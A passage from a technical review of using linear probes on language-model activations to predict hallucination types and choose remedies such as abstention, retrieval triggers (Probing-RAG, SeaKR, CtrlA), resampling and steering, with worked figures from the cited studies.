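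The test in the table is also easier than the task a router would face. "All the others" includes correct answers and refusals, while a router that acts on a warning has to distinguish one kind of error from another. The activations also come from an answer the model has already written, so the scores are weak evidence of how well errors can be predicted from the question alone.

Sorting errors by whether the model knows the answer looks somewhat more promising. Simhi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate correct answers, errors from missing knowledge, and errors made despite having the knowledge. On TriviaQA the classifiers did well above chance for all three models, though the researchers claim only that the types can be told apart "to some extent". *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports higher scores on a simpler task, using a linear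 probe on the last token of a question to predict whether the model knew the answer. The probe's best accuracy was above 85% in most setups.

That 85% excludes questions that the model gets right only now and then. Liang and colleagues sampled five answers per question and scored them for consistency. They counted an answer as correct if its score was above the 65th percentile and incorrect if it was below the 35th. They included a question, as known or unknown, only if all five answers were correct or all five were incorrect. The excluded questions seem to be common, and the choice of remedy is least obvious for them.

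### Familiar names and missing facts

Interpretability research offers one reason why missing knowledge might be detectable in a model's activations before it answers. Ferrando et al. (2025) and Lindsey et al. (2025) found directions in activation space that correspond to whether a model knows a particular entity, such as a person or place. According to Obeso et al., these directions also help determine whether the model attempts an answer or abstains, which is causal evidence that a probe's accuracy alone can't provide.

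It would also explain one way that hallucinations arise. The model declines when a name is unfamiliar, but when the name is familiar and the particular fact is missing, the familiarity signal may be enough to trigger an answer anyway. For example, the training data may include a great deal about a composer but not where his mother was born. A detector built on these directions should therefore work best for obscure names and worst for obscure facts about famous ones.

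Ji and colleagues found a similar signal for news. They asked Llama-2-7B for details about BBC headlines from 2020, which its training data probably covered, and from 2024, after its release. A classifier on its activations distinguished the two groups with 80% accuracy. The researchers matched the groups for length and meaning, but a headline can still reveal its date, so familiarity may not fully explain the result.

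The most direct evidence that a model made an error despite having the information would be finding the right answer in its activations while it writes a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports this in a task where the model had to pick the correct value from competing candidates. When it picked wrongly, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct value 74% of the time, 37 times the rate of guessing. A system could not use this probe directly as a router, because the probe was trained only on trials already known to be wrong.

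### Does the probe track correctness or consistency?

A probe trained on right and wrong answers may learn how settled the model is on an answer rather than whether the answer is right. Models tend to be right when they are settled, so such a probe could still score well. Orgad and colleagues' table fits this reading. On a scale from scattered to settled, "many answers" is at the scattered end and "consistently correct" is at the settled end, and both are easy to predict. "Two competing answers" is in between, and "consistently incorrect" is near the settled end, mixed in with correct answers.

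*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) puts the charge bluntly: detection techniques detect consistency, not correctness. The most careful test is by Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, who used multiple-choice questions because both quantities can then be calculated exactly. Accuracy on a question is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Consistency is

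Con = 1 − H(p) / log M

where H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. It is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others has an accuracy of 0.01 and a consistency of 0.88. A true error detector should output something near the first number.

Yax and colleagues trained ten open models, each with LoRA adapters and a linear probe, to predict their own accuracy before answering. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and none of the test topics appeared in training. The training appeared to work very well, with a correlation of 0.73 between predicted and true accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the untrained models stated in words.

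On medical questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The predictions never fell below 25%, the rate of guessing among four options, even on the many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option and its accuracy was close to zero. On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

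The researchers attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training data. Their arithmetic topics were close to the training data, while philosophy and ophthalmology were far from it. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions again tracked consistency. Across 38,581 individual test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the prediction came to consistency. Consistency tracking also emerged earlier in training than accuracy tracking, and it persisted when they moved the probe to the middle of the network, where accuracy tracking largely disappeared.

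Yax and colleagues suggest that on questions similar to its training data, a model learns how often it is right about a topic, much as an outside observer could. On other questions, it can only use how strongly it favors its answer. If it learned a falsehood as firmly as a truth, the two may look the same in its activations, and no probe could then tell them apart.

That conclusion may be too strong for probes applied to the answer itself. The predictors in this experiment used only the question and the options. When Orgad and colleagues used an answer-token probe to choose among 30 sampled answers, it often picked the right one even when the model usually answered incorrectly. A probe that measured only consistency would have picked the most common answer.

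Some evidence also suggests that confident errors look different from confident correct answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%. Agreement among repeated samples was almost useless for finding the errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the final layer's output distribution did better, at 0.69 and 0.73. The small probabilities of the words not chosen apparently still carry some information about which answers are wrong. But computing this entropy requires only the output probabilities, so the result does not yet justify using a probe.

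A detector of consistency would still help in choosing a remedy. It could distinguish questions the model answers differently across samples from those it answers the same way each time, and so indicate whether more samples would produce anything new. But it would mark a consistently wrong answer as safe, and an outside document helps most with that kind of error.

### Predicting several failures at once

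Two papers extend type prediction beyond trivia. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes separate linear probes for errors in selecting a tool and errors in naming its arguments, in models that call outside software. Both kinds of probe use activations at the last input token. The selection probes were consistently more accurate, and their signal peaked at earlier layers. For models that describe images, *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) presents a probe that scores every token for five types of hallucination. One version first estimates whether the response and the token contain any hallucination, then uses these estimates to scale the scores for each type.

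*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to find invented names, one probe to grade corrections, and another to grade retractions. Because the system grades the remedy, it doesn't have to identify the kind of error, but it has to try the remedy first.

The most demanding study concerns mathematical reasoning. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, took wrong solutions from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and restarted the model from many points along each one. At each point they measured how often the new continuations reached the right answer. They then sorted the failures by the best success rate still available at or after each step:

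- **Capability gap:** the rate is 10% or less from the very beginning.
- **Fatal step** (their term is "PIT"): the rate starts above 10% and drops to that level or below partway through, for good.
- **Near miss:** the rate stays above 10% to the end, although this attempt failed.

If restarts succeed 60% of the time from the beginning, 50% after step one, 60% after step two and never after step three, step three is fatal. The types suggest that a model should try again after a near miss, go back to the step before a fatal one, and get outside help or abstain when it has a capability gap.

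An ordinary probe for correctness was a poor guide to these types. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it rated 81% of the solutions with a fatal step as more likely right than wrong. It missed nearly the same share of capability gaps but only 47% of near misses, so it was better at catching the failures that a simple retry might fix. A second probe, trained differently on the same activations, ranked fatal steps and near misses in the opposite order. Subhnil and colleagues conclude that the order depends on how the probe is trained and can't be treated as a fact about the model.

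Finding the fatal step was harder still. In all ten runs with the smaller model, a probe trained to find it did no better than a rule that guesses the step from the length of the solution. The labels may partly explain this, since they are based on 4 to 16 restarts per point. Also, for about half of the solutions, the activations stored for the final step came from an earlier step.

### What a fair test would compare

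Above-chance accuracy is a low standard for a predictor of error type, because much simpler methods can also meet it. The simplest uses only the wording of the question. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calls such a method's score a floor and finds that it is close to chance on most collections of true and false statements, so the wording gave probes on those collections little help. The floor may be much higher for forecasts from natural questions, as the correlation of 0.62 at layer 0 suggests.

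A second comparison is with sampling. Five sampled answers to the Welsh question would all be Caerleon about 84% of the time, while five answers to a question that drew 22 different answers would rarely agree. A few samples can therefore separate a settled answer from a scattered one without any training. Like semantic entropy, sampling misses settled wrong answers, so those are the errors on which a probe has to improve on it. A third comparison is with an ordinary correctness probe, whose single score might already contain everything the type predictor has found.

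Controls can also show what information a probe uses. In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura study probes that detect hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents. They compare the full input with versions that leave out the document, or both the document and the question, and they add a control with shuffled labels. If a probe does as well on the answer alone, its accuracy doesn't depend on comparing the answer with the document.

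Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance that a probe had to beat the best method without activations by at least 0.05 AUROC, with an interval for the difference that excluded zero, to count as using information in the activations. Their correctness probe fell short, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.77 or 0.78 for a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked. A separate classifier for telling capability gaps from fatal steps met the standard on the larger model, where it beat the best alternative by 0.055, but narrowly missed it on the smaller, at 0.049. This classifier works only on a finished solution that is already known to be wrong.

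## When the model lacks the knowledge, should it abstain or look the answer up?

Abstaining can prevent wrong answers, but the model has to search to get more questions right. Searching makes a large difference for obscure subjects. *CTRLA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Mistral-7B on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works that are often little known. The model answered 26% of the questions correctly from memory and 52% when given documents from one search per question.

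Searching takes time and may find nothing useful, and a bad document can lead the model to a wrong answer when it would otherwise have been right. Abstaining withholds some correct answers from the user, because every detector flags some by mistake.

### The price of an abstention

Two numbers describe a system that abstains: the share of questions it answers and the accuracy of those answers. Take the ten invented answers used earlier to explain AUROC, and suppose the system withholds every answer with a score above the threshold:

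| Threshold | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 0.85 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. If c is 1, the threshold of 0.85 scores highest, with 4 points. If c is 3, the threshold of 0.3 scores highest, with 3 points, while answering everything loses 6. An answer with probability p of being wrong has an expected value of (1 − p) − cp, so the system should give it only if p < 1/(1 + c), which is 25% when c is 3. Applying this rule requires scores that are accurate as probabilities, which a high AUROC doesn't guarantee.

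Obeso and colleagues tried selective answering with their token-by-token probe on SimpleQA. If any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped the model and replied that it didn't know. For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, while the share of questions attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Per 1,000 questions, that works out as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
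|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones. On the points scheme above, this improves the score whenever an error loses more than about a quarter of the points a right answer earns. But the remaining right and wrong answers are nearly equal in number, so if an error loses noticeably more points than a right answer earns, refusing every question in the set would score better.

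The four other models that Obeso and colleagues tested lost 46% to 71% of their right answers. The researchers consider a loss of about half impractical where users expect both accuracy and help. Their experiment compares the probe only with no monitoring. A threshold on the model's output probabilities might have done nearly as well, since a score based on those probabilities ranked errors almost as accurately as the probe on short trivia answers from the smaller Llama.

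### Training the model to admit ignorance

Obeso and colleagues found that when they trained their LoRA adapters with little restraint, the model sometimes became more cautious even without a threshold for abstaining. Asked to name a referee, the original Llama-3.3-70B confidently gave a wrong name. With the adapters, it also gave a wrong name but added that it could not confirm it. This evidence is anecdotal, and such adapters also made general answers worse. In tests on the smaller Llama, a judge model preferred the altered version's answers to the original's only about a third of the time.

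CASAL, a method by Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), produces this caution on purpose by training it into the model's weights. It has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each training question. Label the question known if at least seven are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and drop the rest.
2. Record the activation at the last token of each question, at one chosen layer. Average these activations over the known questions and over the unknown ones, and use the difference to set a target for each question.
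3. Train part of that layer to produce the targets, then put the new weights back into the model.

If a(x) is the activation for question x, and ā_u and ā_k are the averages for unknown and known questions, the targets are

t(x) = a(x) + α(ā_u − ā_k) if x is unknown

t(x) = a(x) + α(ā_k − ā_u) if x is known

where α sets the strength. Suppose the activation were a single number, with an average of 2 for unknown questions and −1 for known ones, and α were 1. An unknown question at 1.5 would get a target of 4.5, and a known one at −0.5 a target of −3.5. Training therefore widens a gap that already exists. It needs no examples of the model saying "I don't know", presumably because the model already tends to decline when its activations lie far enough on the unknown side.

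These are the results on questions held out from training:

| | Unknown questions answered wrongly | Known questions refused | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, before | 51% | 8% | 96% |
| TriviaQA, after | 32% | 12% | 90% |
| PopQA, before | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| PopQA, after | 23% | 19% | 84% |

The refusals and the accuracy add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy figure must leave out refused questions. If so, the model's accuracy on all the TriviaQA questions it knew, including those it refused, fell from about 88% to 80%. Simhi and colleagues' models knew the answers to about two thirds of TriviaQA. At that proportion, CASAL would prevent about six wrong answers per 100 questions and lose about six right ones. The tradeoff is far better when the model knows few of the answers. If a model knew a quarter of PopQA, CASAL would prevent about 38 wrong answers per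 100 questions and lose fewer than two right ones.

Even these losses are uncertain, because another table in the paper starts from the same TriviaQA baseline and shows no loss. The results on another dataset, EntityQA, are even harder to interpret. The paper reports that the rate of wrong answers to unknown questions fell from 50.74% to 11.72%. But that starting rate and the starting accuracy of 95.82% are identical to the TriviaQA figures, and elsewhere the paper gives the starting accuracy on EntityQA as 88.59%.

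CASAL's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is mostly efficiency. Three standard methods reduced wrong answers on unknown TriviaQA questions to 33–35%, close to CASAL's 32%, but they refused more of the known questions (15–18%) than CASAL did. On PopQA, all four methods did about equally well. CASAL matched the others with 640 training examples instead of 12,800 and used about a thirtieth of the computation per token.

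Training the behaviour into the weights removes the need for a probe at run time, but it also removes the adjustable threshold, so a hospital and a quiz app that wanted different levels of caution would need differently trained models. CASAL also trains the model to answer questions it knows, so it is unlikely to prevent an error on a question that the model usually gets right.

### Confident errors get past most methods

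Simhi and colleagues tested whether abstention methods stop errors that a model makes confidently despite knowing the answer. They scored each method by the share of these errors it stopped. The methods were prompts meant to make the model more careful, measures of certainty such as agreement among samples, and a linear probe on layer 15.

On Natural Questions, averaged over the models, the prompts stopped the smallest share of confident errors that the models made despite knowing the answer. The certainty measures did somewhat better, but much worse than on errors in general. The probe did better than both, and its score was only slightly lower than on other errors. Simhi and colleagues then trained a second probe on data in which they had raised the share of these confident errors to 65%, and it beat the existing methods by 1% to 5%.

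The certainty measures did poorly partly because Simhi and colleagues selected these errors for the model's certainty, which puts any method that looks for uncertainty at a disadvantage. This selection affects the prompts less and the probe hardly at all. The probe's steady performance is therefore more informative, and it fits the evidence that activations contain information beyond the model's stated confidence.

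Judging by the shares given earlier, these errors make up only about 1% to 4% of all errors on trivia questions, so the practical gain there is probably small. Abstaining is also wasteful in these cases, because the model could have given the right answer.

### Letting a probe decide when to search

A system could avoid the decision by searching for every question, but the retrieved documents can cause errors. *Probing-RAG* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2024) took questions that the small model Gemma-2B had answered correctly from memory and asked them again with documents from one search. The model then got 15% to 30% of them wrong, depending on the dataset.

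Their system, also called Probing-RAG, searches only when a probe predicts that the current answer is wrong:

1. The model writes a short explanation and an answer without any documents.
2. At several layers, the system averages the activations over all the tokens of this draft, which gives one vector per layer.
3. A small neural network for each layer turns its vector into two scores, one for searching and one for stopping. The system adds up the scores across layers.
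4. The system searches if the total for searching plus a constant θ is higher than the total for stopping. A higher θ means more searches. The query includes the question and the draft.
5. The model writes a new draft with the documents in its prompt, and the system scores that draft in the same way. This continues until stopping wins or the system reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Baek and colleagues trained the probe on 26,060 drafts, half right and half wrong. They collected these drafts by having the model answer each question both with and without documents. They labeled each draft only as right or wrong, so the probe can't predict whether a search would help. It will also trigger a search when the model has the fact but failed to produce it.

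They tested the system on 500 questions from each of five datasets. Average accuracy was as follows:

| | Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.2% | 24.4% |
| One search for every question | 27.4% | 32.4% |
| Probing-RAG | 35.8% | 34.7% |

With Gemma-2B, the system made 1,988 searches for 2,500 questions, about a fifth fewer than if it had searched once for each. It did not search for 57% of the questions, and when it searched more than once, it averaged about 2.7 searches per question. It also turned fewer of the model's correct answers from memory into wrong ones, between 3% and 9%.

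The lead over rival systems depends on the scoring measure. DRAGIN, which decides when to search from the model's output probabilities, was more than ten points behind on accuracy with Gemma-2B. By exact match, a stricter measure that penalises extra words, it was almost level, at 22.4% compared with 22.8%, but it needed nearly seven times as many searches.

### Two other triggers

SeaKR (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures disagreement among the activations of several samples, much as semantic entropy measures disagreement among their meanings, so it needs no probe trained on right and wrong answers. Before each step of its reasoning, the model (LLaMA-2-7B-chat in the main tests) writes 20 possible continuations. The system takes the middle-layer activation at the end of each one and computes the determinant of the matrix of dot products between them, after a small adjustment for numerical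 stability.

The determinant is small when the vectors point the same way. For two vectors of length 1 whose dot product is ρ, it is

1·1 − ρ·ρ = 1 − ρ²

SeaKR's uncertainty score is 0 if two vectors are identical and 1 if they are at right angles. The same principle applies to 20 vectors, and SeaKR searches if the score exceeds a threshold. It then puts each of the top three passages in the prompt in turn and keeps the one that gives the lowest score.

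CtrlA, a system by Liu and colleagues, decides whether to search for information while the model is writing. To find a "confidence" direction, they had the model process the same statements twice, once told to pretend to be a confident person and once an unconfident one, and took the main direction in which the two sets of activations differed. The system projects each new token's activation onto this direction at every layer and averages the results. If any new content word in a sentence scores below a threshold, the system searches and the model rewrites the sentence. In a small check, the method flagged 42 of 50 unanswerable questions and 3 of 50 answerable ones.

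| | Probing-RAG | SeaKR | CtrlA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations it reads | Average over a draft, at several layers | End of 20 samples, at the middle layer | Every token, at all layers |
| Right and wrong answers needed | 26,060 for training | Some for tuning | None for the directions |
| When it searches | The probe expects an error | The samples diverge | A new word scores low, or the model declines |
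| Gain over always searching | 8.4 points (Gemma-2B), 2.3 (Mistral-7B) | 0.3 to 2.1 points | 13.7 points (TriviaQA), 9.9 (PopQA) |
| Searches per question | 0.8 | At most 1 on simple questions | 2.0 and 3.3 on two multi-step datasets |

The gains are in accuracy, except for SeaKR's, which are in F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. The baselines also differ. CtrlA's gains are over a single search before answering, and they include the effects of better search queries and of steering the model along an "honesty" direction. Without the steering, its accuracy on PopQA falls from 61.8% to 58.5%. SeaKR's gains are over the same system searching at every step, so they reflect the trigger alone.

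CtrlA is a poor way to reduce searches. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it searched 3.3 times per question, slightly more often than DRAGIN. On TriviaQA, it searched for about 80% or more of the questions at every threshold tried, although Mistral-7B can answer more than half of them from memory.

### How much of the gain comes from the activations?

The clearest evidence comes from SeaKR's own tests, in which Yao and colleagues replaced one part of the system at a time. When they replaced the activation score throughout with an entropy score based on output probabilities, F1 fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points across three datasets. With perplexity instead, it fell by 1.2 to 2.7 points. When they kept the activation score but used the search engine's first passage instead of choosing among three, F1 fell by 1.1 to 2.8 points. They conclude that choosing which passage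 to use matters more than choosing when to search.

Each dataset in this test had 500 questions, so a score near 36% has a standard error of about two points. Comparing the systems on the same questions reduces the noise, but a gap of 0.3 or 0.6 points could still easily be due to chance. The activation score still beat every alternative on all three datasets, which suggests a modest advantage.

Comparisons between rival papers are less reliable. FLARE, a simple system, searches whenever the model writes an improbable token. With Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, Baek and colleagues found that it scored 5 points lower than searching once for every question, while Liu and colleagues, using the same family of model and questions from the same dataset, found that it scored 10 points higher. Their search set-ups differed, which shows how much the rest of the pipeline matters. Both teams were also promoting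 their own systems, and neither result settles whether reading activations is worth the extra effort.

In a bank's customer-support system, activations had a clearer advantage. In *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) scored answers that Llama-3.1-8B wrote from retrieved documents. Their activation-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.66 for a score based on output probabilities and 0.63 for a separate model fine-tuned to check the answer against the documents. The answers were long, which may explain the gap. In a long answer, many improbable words are harmless, and the probability score doesn't distinguish them from the words that matter.

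### When a search costs almost nothing

If searching takes little computation, deciding whether to search can take more than it saves. Probing-RAG saved 512 searches over 2,500 questions compared with searching once for each. But it drafts an answer before deciding whether to search and another after each search, which makes up to 1,988 extra drafts, and generating text may well take more computation than querying an index. SeaKR generates 20 samples to decide on one search. Yao and colleagues report that generating them in parallel takes about as long as generating one, but this doesn't remove the extra computation. A probe that uses only the question would avoid most of this computation but lose some accuracy.

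Protecting right answers from bad documents is a better reason to have a trigger. This benefit may shrink as models improve, because a model that is better at ignoring irrelevant text would lose less by searching every time. Searching once for every question lowered Gemma-2B's average accuracy by 1.8 points but raised Mistral-7B's by 8 points, and Probing-RAG's lead over constant searching was much smaller on Mistral. All three systems ran on models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 13 billion parameters.

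However, a search may send a patient's details to an outside company, or a database may charge for each request. An agent that works through hundreds of steps may also fill its prompt with documents it doesn't need. In such cases, a trigger that reduces the number of searches can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

### Confidence after a search

A detector is still useful in a system that always searches, because its score can be used to decide whether to show the resulting answer. But the score may mean something different once the prompt contains documents. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, the question was whether the film-maker Alejandro Jodorowsky or the director Philip Saville lived longer. The model gave Jodorowsky's birth date as 7 July 1929, and SeaKR's uncertainty score was −4.4, above the threshold of −6, so the system searched. The first passage it found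 didn't give a birth date and left the score at −4.37. The second gave the correct date, 17 February 1929, but only lowered the score to −4.91, which was still above the threshold.

SeaKR picked the right passage, but the score was still above the threshold that triggers a search when there are no documents. Although this is only one example, it suggests that a threshold chosen for answers from memory can't simply be reused for answers from documents.

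A false document could instead make the model confident in an error. SeaKR keeps the passage that leaves the model least uncertain, so it might choose a clear but false passage over a vague but true one. A score based on agreement among samples would then not detect the error. Yao and colleagues searched Wikipedia, where plainly false passages are fairly rare. The risk is greater on the open web or in a company archive full of outdated instructions.

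Confidence scores can also be misleading when the model refuses to answer. The honesty steering in CtrlA makes the model say it doesn't know more often, and the model is confident when it does so. The confidence monitor therefore doesn't trigger a search, even though the model needs one. Liu and colleagues added a separate rule that triggers a search when the response contains typical refusal phrases.

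The obvious solution is to train the detector on answers written with retrieved documents. Probing-RAG does this for half of its training data, and Huang and colleagues did it for all of theirs. Their system, built at the bank Capital One, helps support staff find the right procedure for a customer's problem. It always searches for documents before answering. A small recurrent network then reads the answer's activations in order and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system hides the answer. Staff gave feedback on answers in daily use, and experts reviewed a sample to produce the training labels.

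| Threshold | Answers withheld | Shown answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 52% | 97% |

Huang and colleagues highlight the threshold of 0.5, but 0.1 looks like a better choice. Of 1,000 answers, about 100 are wrong. At 0.1, the system withholds 144 answers and still shows about 50 wrong ones. At 0.5, it withholds 299 answers, about four in five of them right, and still shows about 35 wrong ones. Moving from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore withholds roughly 16 more wrong answers and about 140 more right ones, or about nine right answers for every wrong one. These counts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

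Abstaining may be acceptable in a bank, where a wrong instruction can be costly and staff can look up the procedure themselves. It would be much harder to justify for a user who has no other way to get the answer.

The score also depended heavily on the documents. When Huang and colleagues cut their number from seven to one, the share of withheld answers rose from 30% to 48%. Withholding more answers was reasonable, because the search engine ranked the right document first only 54% of the time. But anyone who changes the search engine or the number of documents would have to recheck the threshold.

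Computing the score requires a second run through the language model, which took about 0.2 seconds on average. Reading layer 16 instead of layer 32 cut this to about 0.13 seconds without lowering precision. The questions, documents and labels are confidential, so nobody outside the bank can repeat the test.

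## What can recover the right answer when the model already knows it?

Resampling and steering add no outside facts, so they can only recover an answer the model could already give. This makes them natural candidates for correcting errors the model makes despite knowing the right answer. However, neither method checks the new answer against an outside source. A system that samples 30 answers to a question still has to choose one, and steering can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

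### Choosing among thirty answers

Orgad and colleagues tested whether a probe can make the choice. They sampled 30 answers per question, scored each one with a probe on its last exact answer token, and kept the answer with the highest estimated chance of being right. They compared the result with greedy decoding, a random pick from the 30, and majority vote, which takes the most frequent answer. These are the accuracies for Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, in percent:

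| Questions | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63 | 64 | 67 | 71 |
| Mostly right | 88 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Two competing answers | 32 | 45 | 50 | 78 |
| Mostly one wrong answer, right at least once | 11 | 15 | 0 | 53 |
| Many answers, right at least once | 23 | 19 | 38 | 56 |
| Many answers, never right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe gains one point over greedy decoding where the model is mostly right, and 33 to 46 points in the next three rows. Orgad and colleagues report gains of 30 to 40 points in some cases. Their text attributes one of these gains to questions where the right answer never appears, which is impossible, but their tables list it under the correct category. For the Welsh heritage question, the probe picked Blaenavon, which appeared once, over Caerleon, which appeared 29 times.

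Majority vote scores 0% and 99% because of how the types are defined, so the definitions also account for part of the probe's lead on questions the model mostly gets wrong. The probe's 53% on those questions is still impressive, because a random pick from the same answers is right only 15% of the time.

Across all questions, the gain is much smaller because the model gets many of them right every time or wrong every time. The probe beat greedy decoding by eight points, but majority vote alone beat it by four. On the same trivia questions, the probe beat majority vote by two points with Llama-3-8b-instruct, tied with it on the base Llama, and lost by three on the base Mistral, where it also did slightly worse than greedy decoding. On arithmetic, the probe beat majority vote by 8 to 13 points on three of the four models and tied with it on the fourth.

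Ideally, a system would use majority vote for questions the model mostly gets right and the probe for the rest. But agreement among the samples doesn't show which questions the model mostly gets right, and consistently wrong answers are hard to identify from activations.

Orgad and colleagues say the experiment is a diagnostic tool, not a proposed remedy. They used it to test whether a model's answers match what its activations encode. If they matched, choosing by probe would be about as accurate as greedy decoding. Choosing by probe was more accurate, which shows a mismatch but doesn't show that anyone should generate 30 answers to every question. In their appendix, they are less cautious and suggest resampling with a probe when a model consistently answers incorrectly, though this can't help if all 30 answers are wrong.

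### Answers the model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that a model holds but does not express. They define knowledge by ranking. Take every pair of one right and one wrong answer to a question, and score both answers with some method. Then

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher K than any score based on its output probabilities.

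One example asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The right answer came out ahead in three pairs when answers were ranked by their probability of being generated, in five when the model was asked whether each answer was true, and in all eight when a linear probe scored them. The probe was useful here only because it could compare the candidates. It gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged that right answer as an error.

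The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it was missing. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mostly because Llama was good at judging its own answers when prompted to.

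For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. This result is more convincing because the probe was trained with the model's greedy answers as right examples and high-temperature samples as wrong ones. If it had only learned to recognise likely answers, it would have ranked an answer the model never produced near the bottom.

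This kind of knowledge is out of reach for resampling, as the accuracies show:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Majority vote over 1,000 answers | 22.0% |
| Probe picks from 1,000 answers | 23.7% |
| Probe picks, with the reference answer added by hand | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice from the 1,000 answers | 44.3% |

Sampling a thousand answers and using a probe to choose one raised accuracy by 2.5 points, while a single search per question doubled Mistral-7B's accuracy on PopQA, which also asks about little-known subjects. Better sampling methods might produce some of the right answers that the model knows but didn't generate, but more right answers are lost when the probe chooses. The right answer was among the samples for 44.3% of the questions, and the probe picked it for only about half of these.

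A larger pool of sampled answers can even make choosing harder, because it contains more wrong answers that might get a high score by accident. Suppose each wrong answer has a 2% chance of outscoring the right one, independently of the others. The right answer then ranks first 90% of the time against five wrong answers, but only 13% of the time against 100. Thirty samples may therefore be a better choice than 1,000 even when compute is not a concern.

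### Spending computation where it might help

Generating thirty answers takes about thirty times as much text as generating one, so it would make sense to draw extra samples only where they are likely to help. Predicting that the model will be wrong isn't enough to find those cases, because it may still be wrong after 30 tries. The useful quantity to predict is how much the extra samples would change the chance of a right answer.

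In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) come close to forecasting this, though their system decides when to reason rather than how to allocate samples. They ran each way of answering, such as directly or after written reasoning, on every training question. They then fine-tuned the model so that its activations at the end of the question would predict whether each way would succeed. A second probe reads the finished answer. If the direct answer looks likely to be wrong, the model discards it and reasons.

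The results for Qwen 3.5 4B on multiple-choice medical questions (MedQA) also show how little a few extra samples can buy:

| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 78.8% | 9.8 |
| Majority of three direct answers | 80.0% | 29.1 |
| HARISSA | 85.7% | 33.0 |
| Always reason first | 86.2% | 81.0 |

HARISSA took only slightly longer than the three-answer vote and gained 6.9 points over a direct answer, while the vote gained 1.2. The difference is mostly because reasoning helps more than voting on these questions. The probes' contribution is saving 48 seconds compared with always reasoning.

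The system also doesn't use its forecasts to estimate how much full reasoning would help. The first probe can skip every way of answering except the last, which is full reasoning and takes the most compute. The model can therefore still reason in full about a question it would get wrong either way, and only afterwards can the system pass the question to a person.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains a linear probe to predict directly whether an intervention will work. The intervention takes an activation from a run in which the model reasoned and copies it into a run in which the model answered at once. This recovered the answer for 17% of the activations from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. As a remedy, it would save little computation, because the model has to do the reasoning first to produce an activation to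 copy.

Dropping weak samples early would also reduce computation. The probe would have to separate good and bad answers to the same question, which an ordinary AUROC doesn't measure. A probe that only recognises hard questions can have a high AUROC across a dataset, but would give all 30 answers to one question the same score. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested both abilities in models that run the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer appeared, a probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the text. A stronger text-based predictor did about as well as the activations across questions, but the activations still held some information for distinguishing two answers to the same question. The evidence is thin, since only 45 of the 412 answers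 in the AUROC test were wrong.

### Pushing the activations

The most common recipe for steering uses two averages:

h′ = h + α(m_correct − m_hallucinated)
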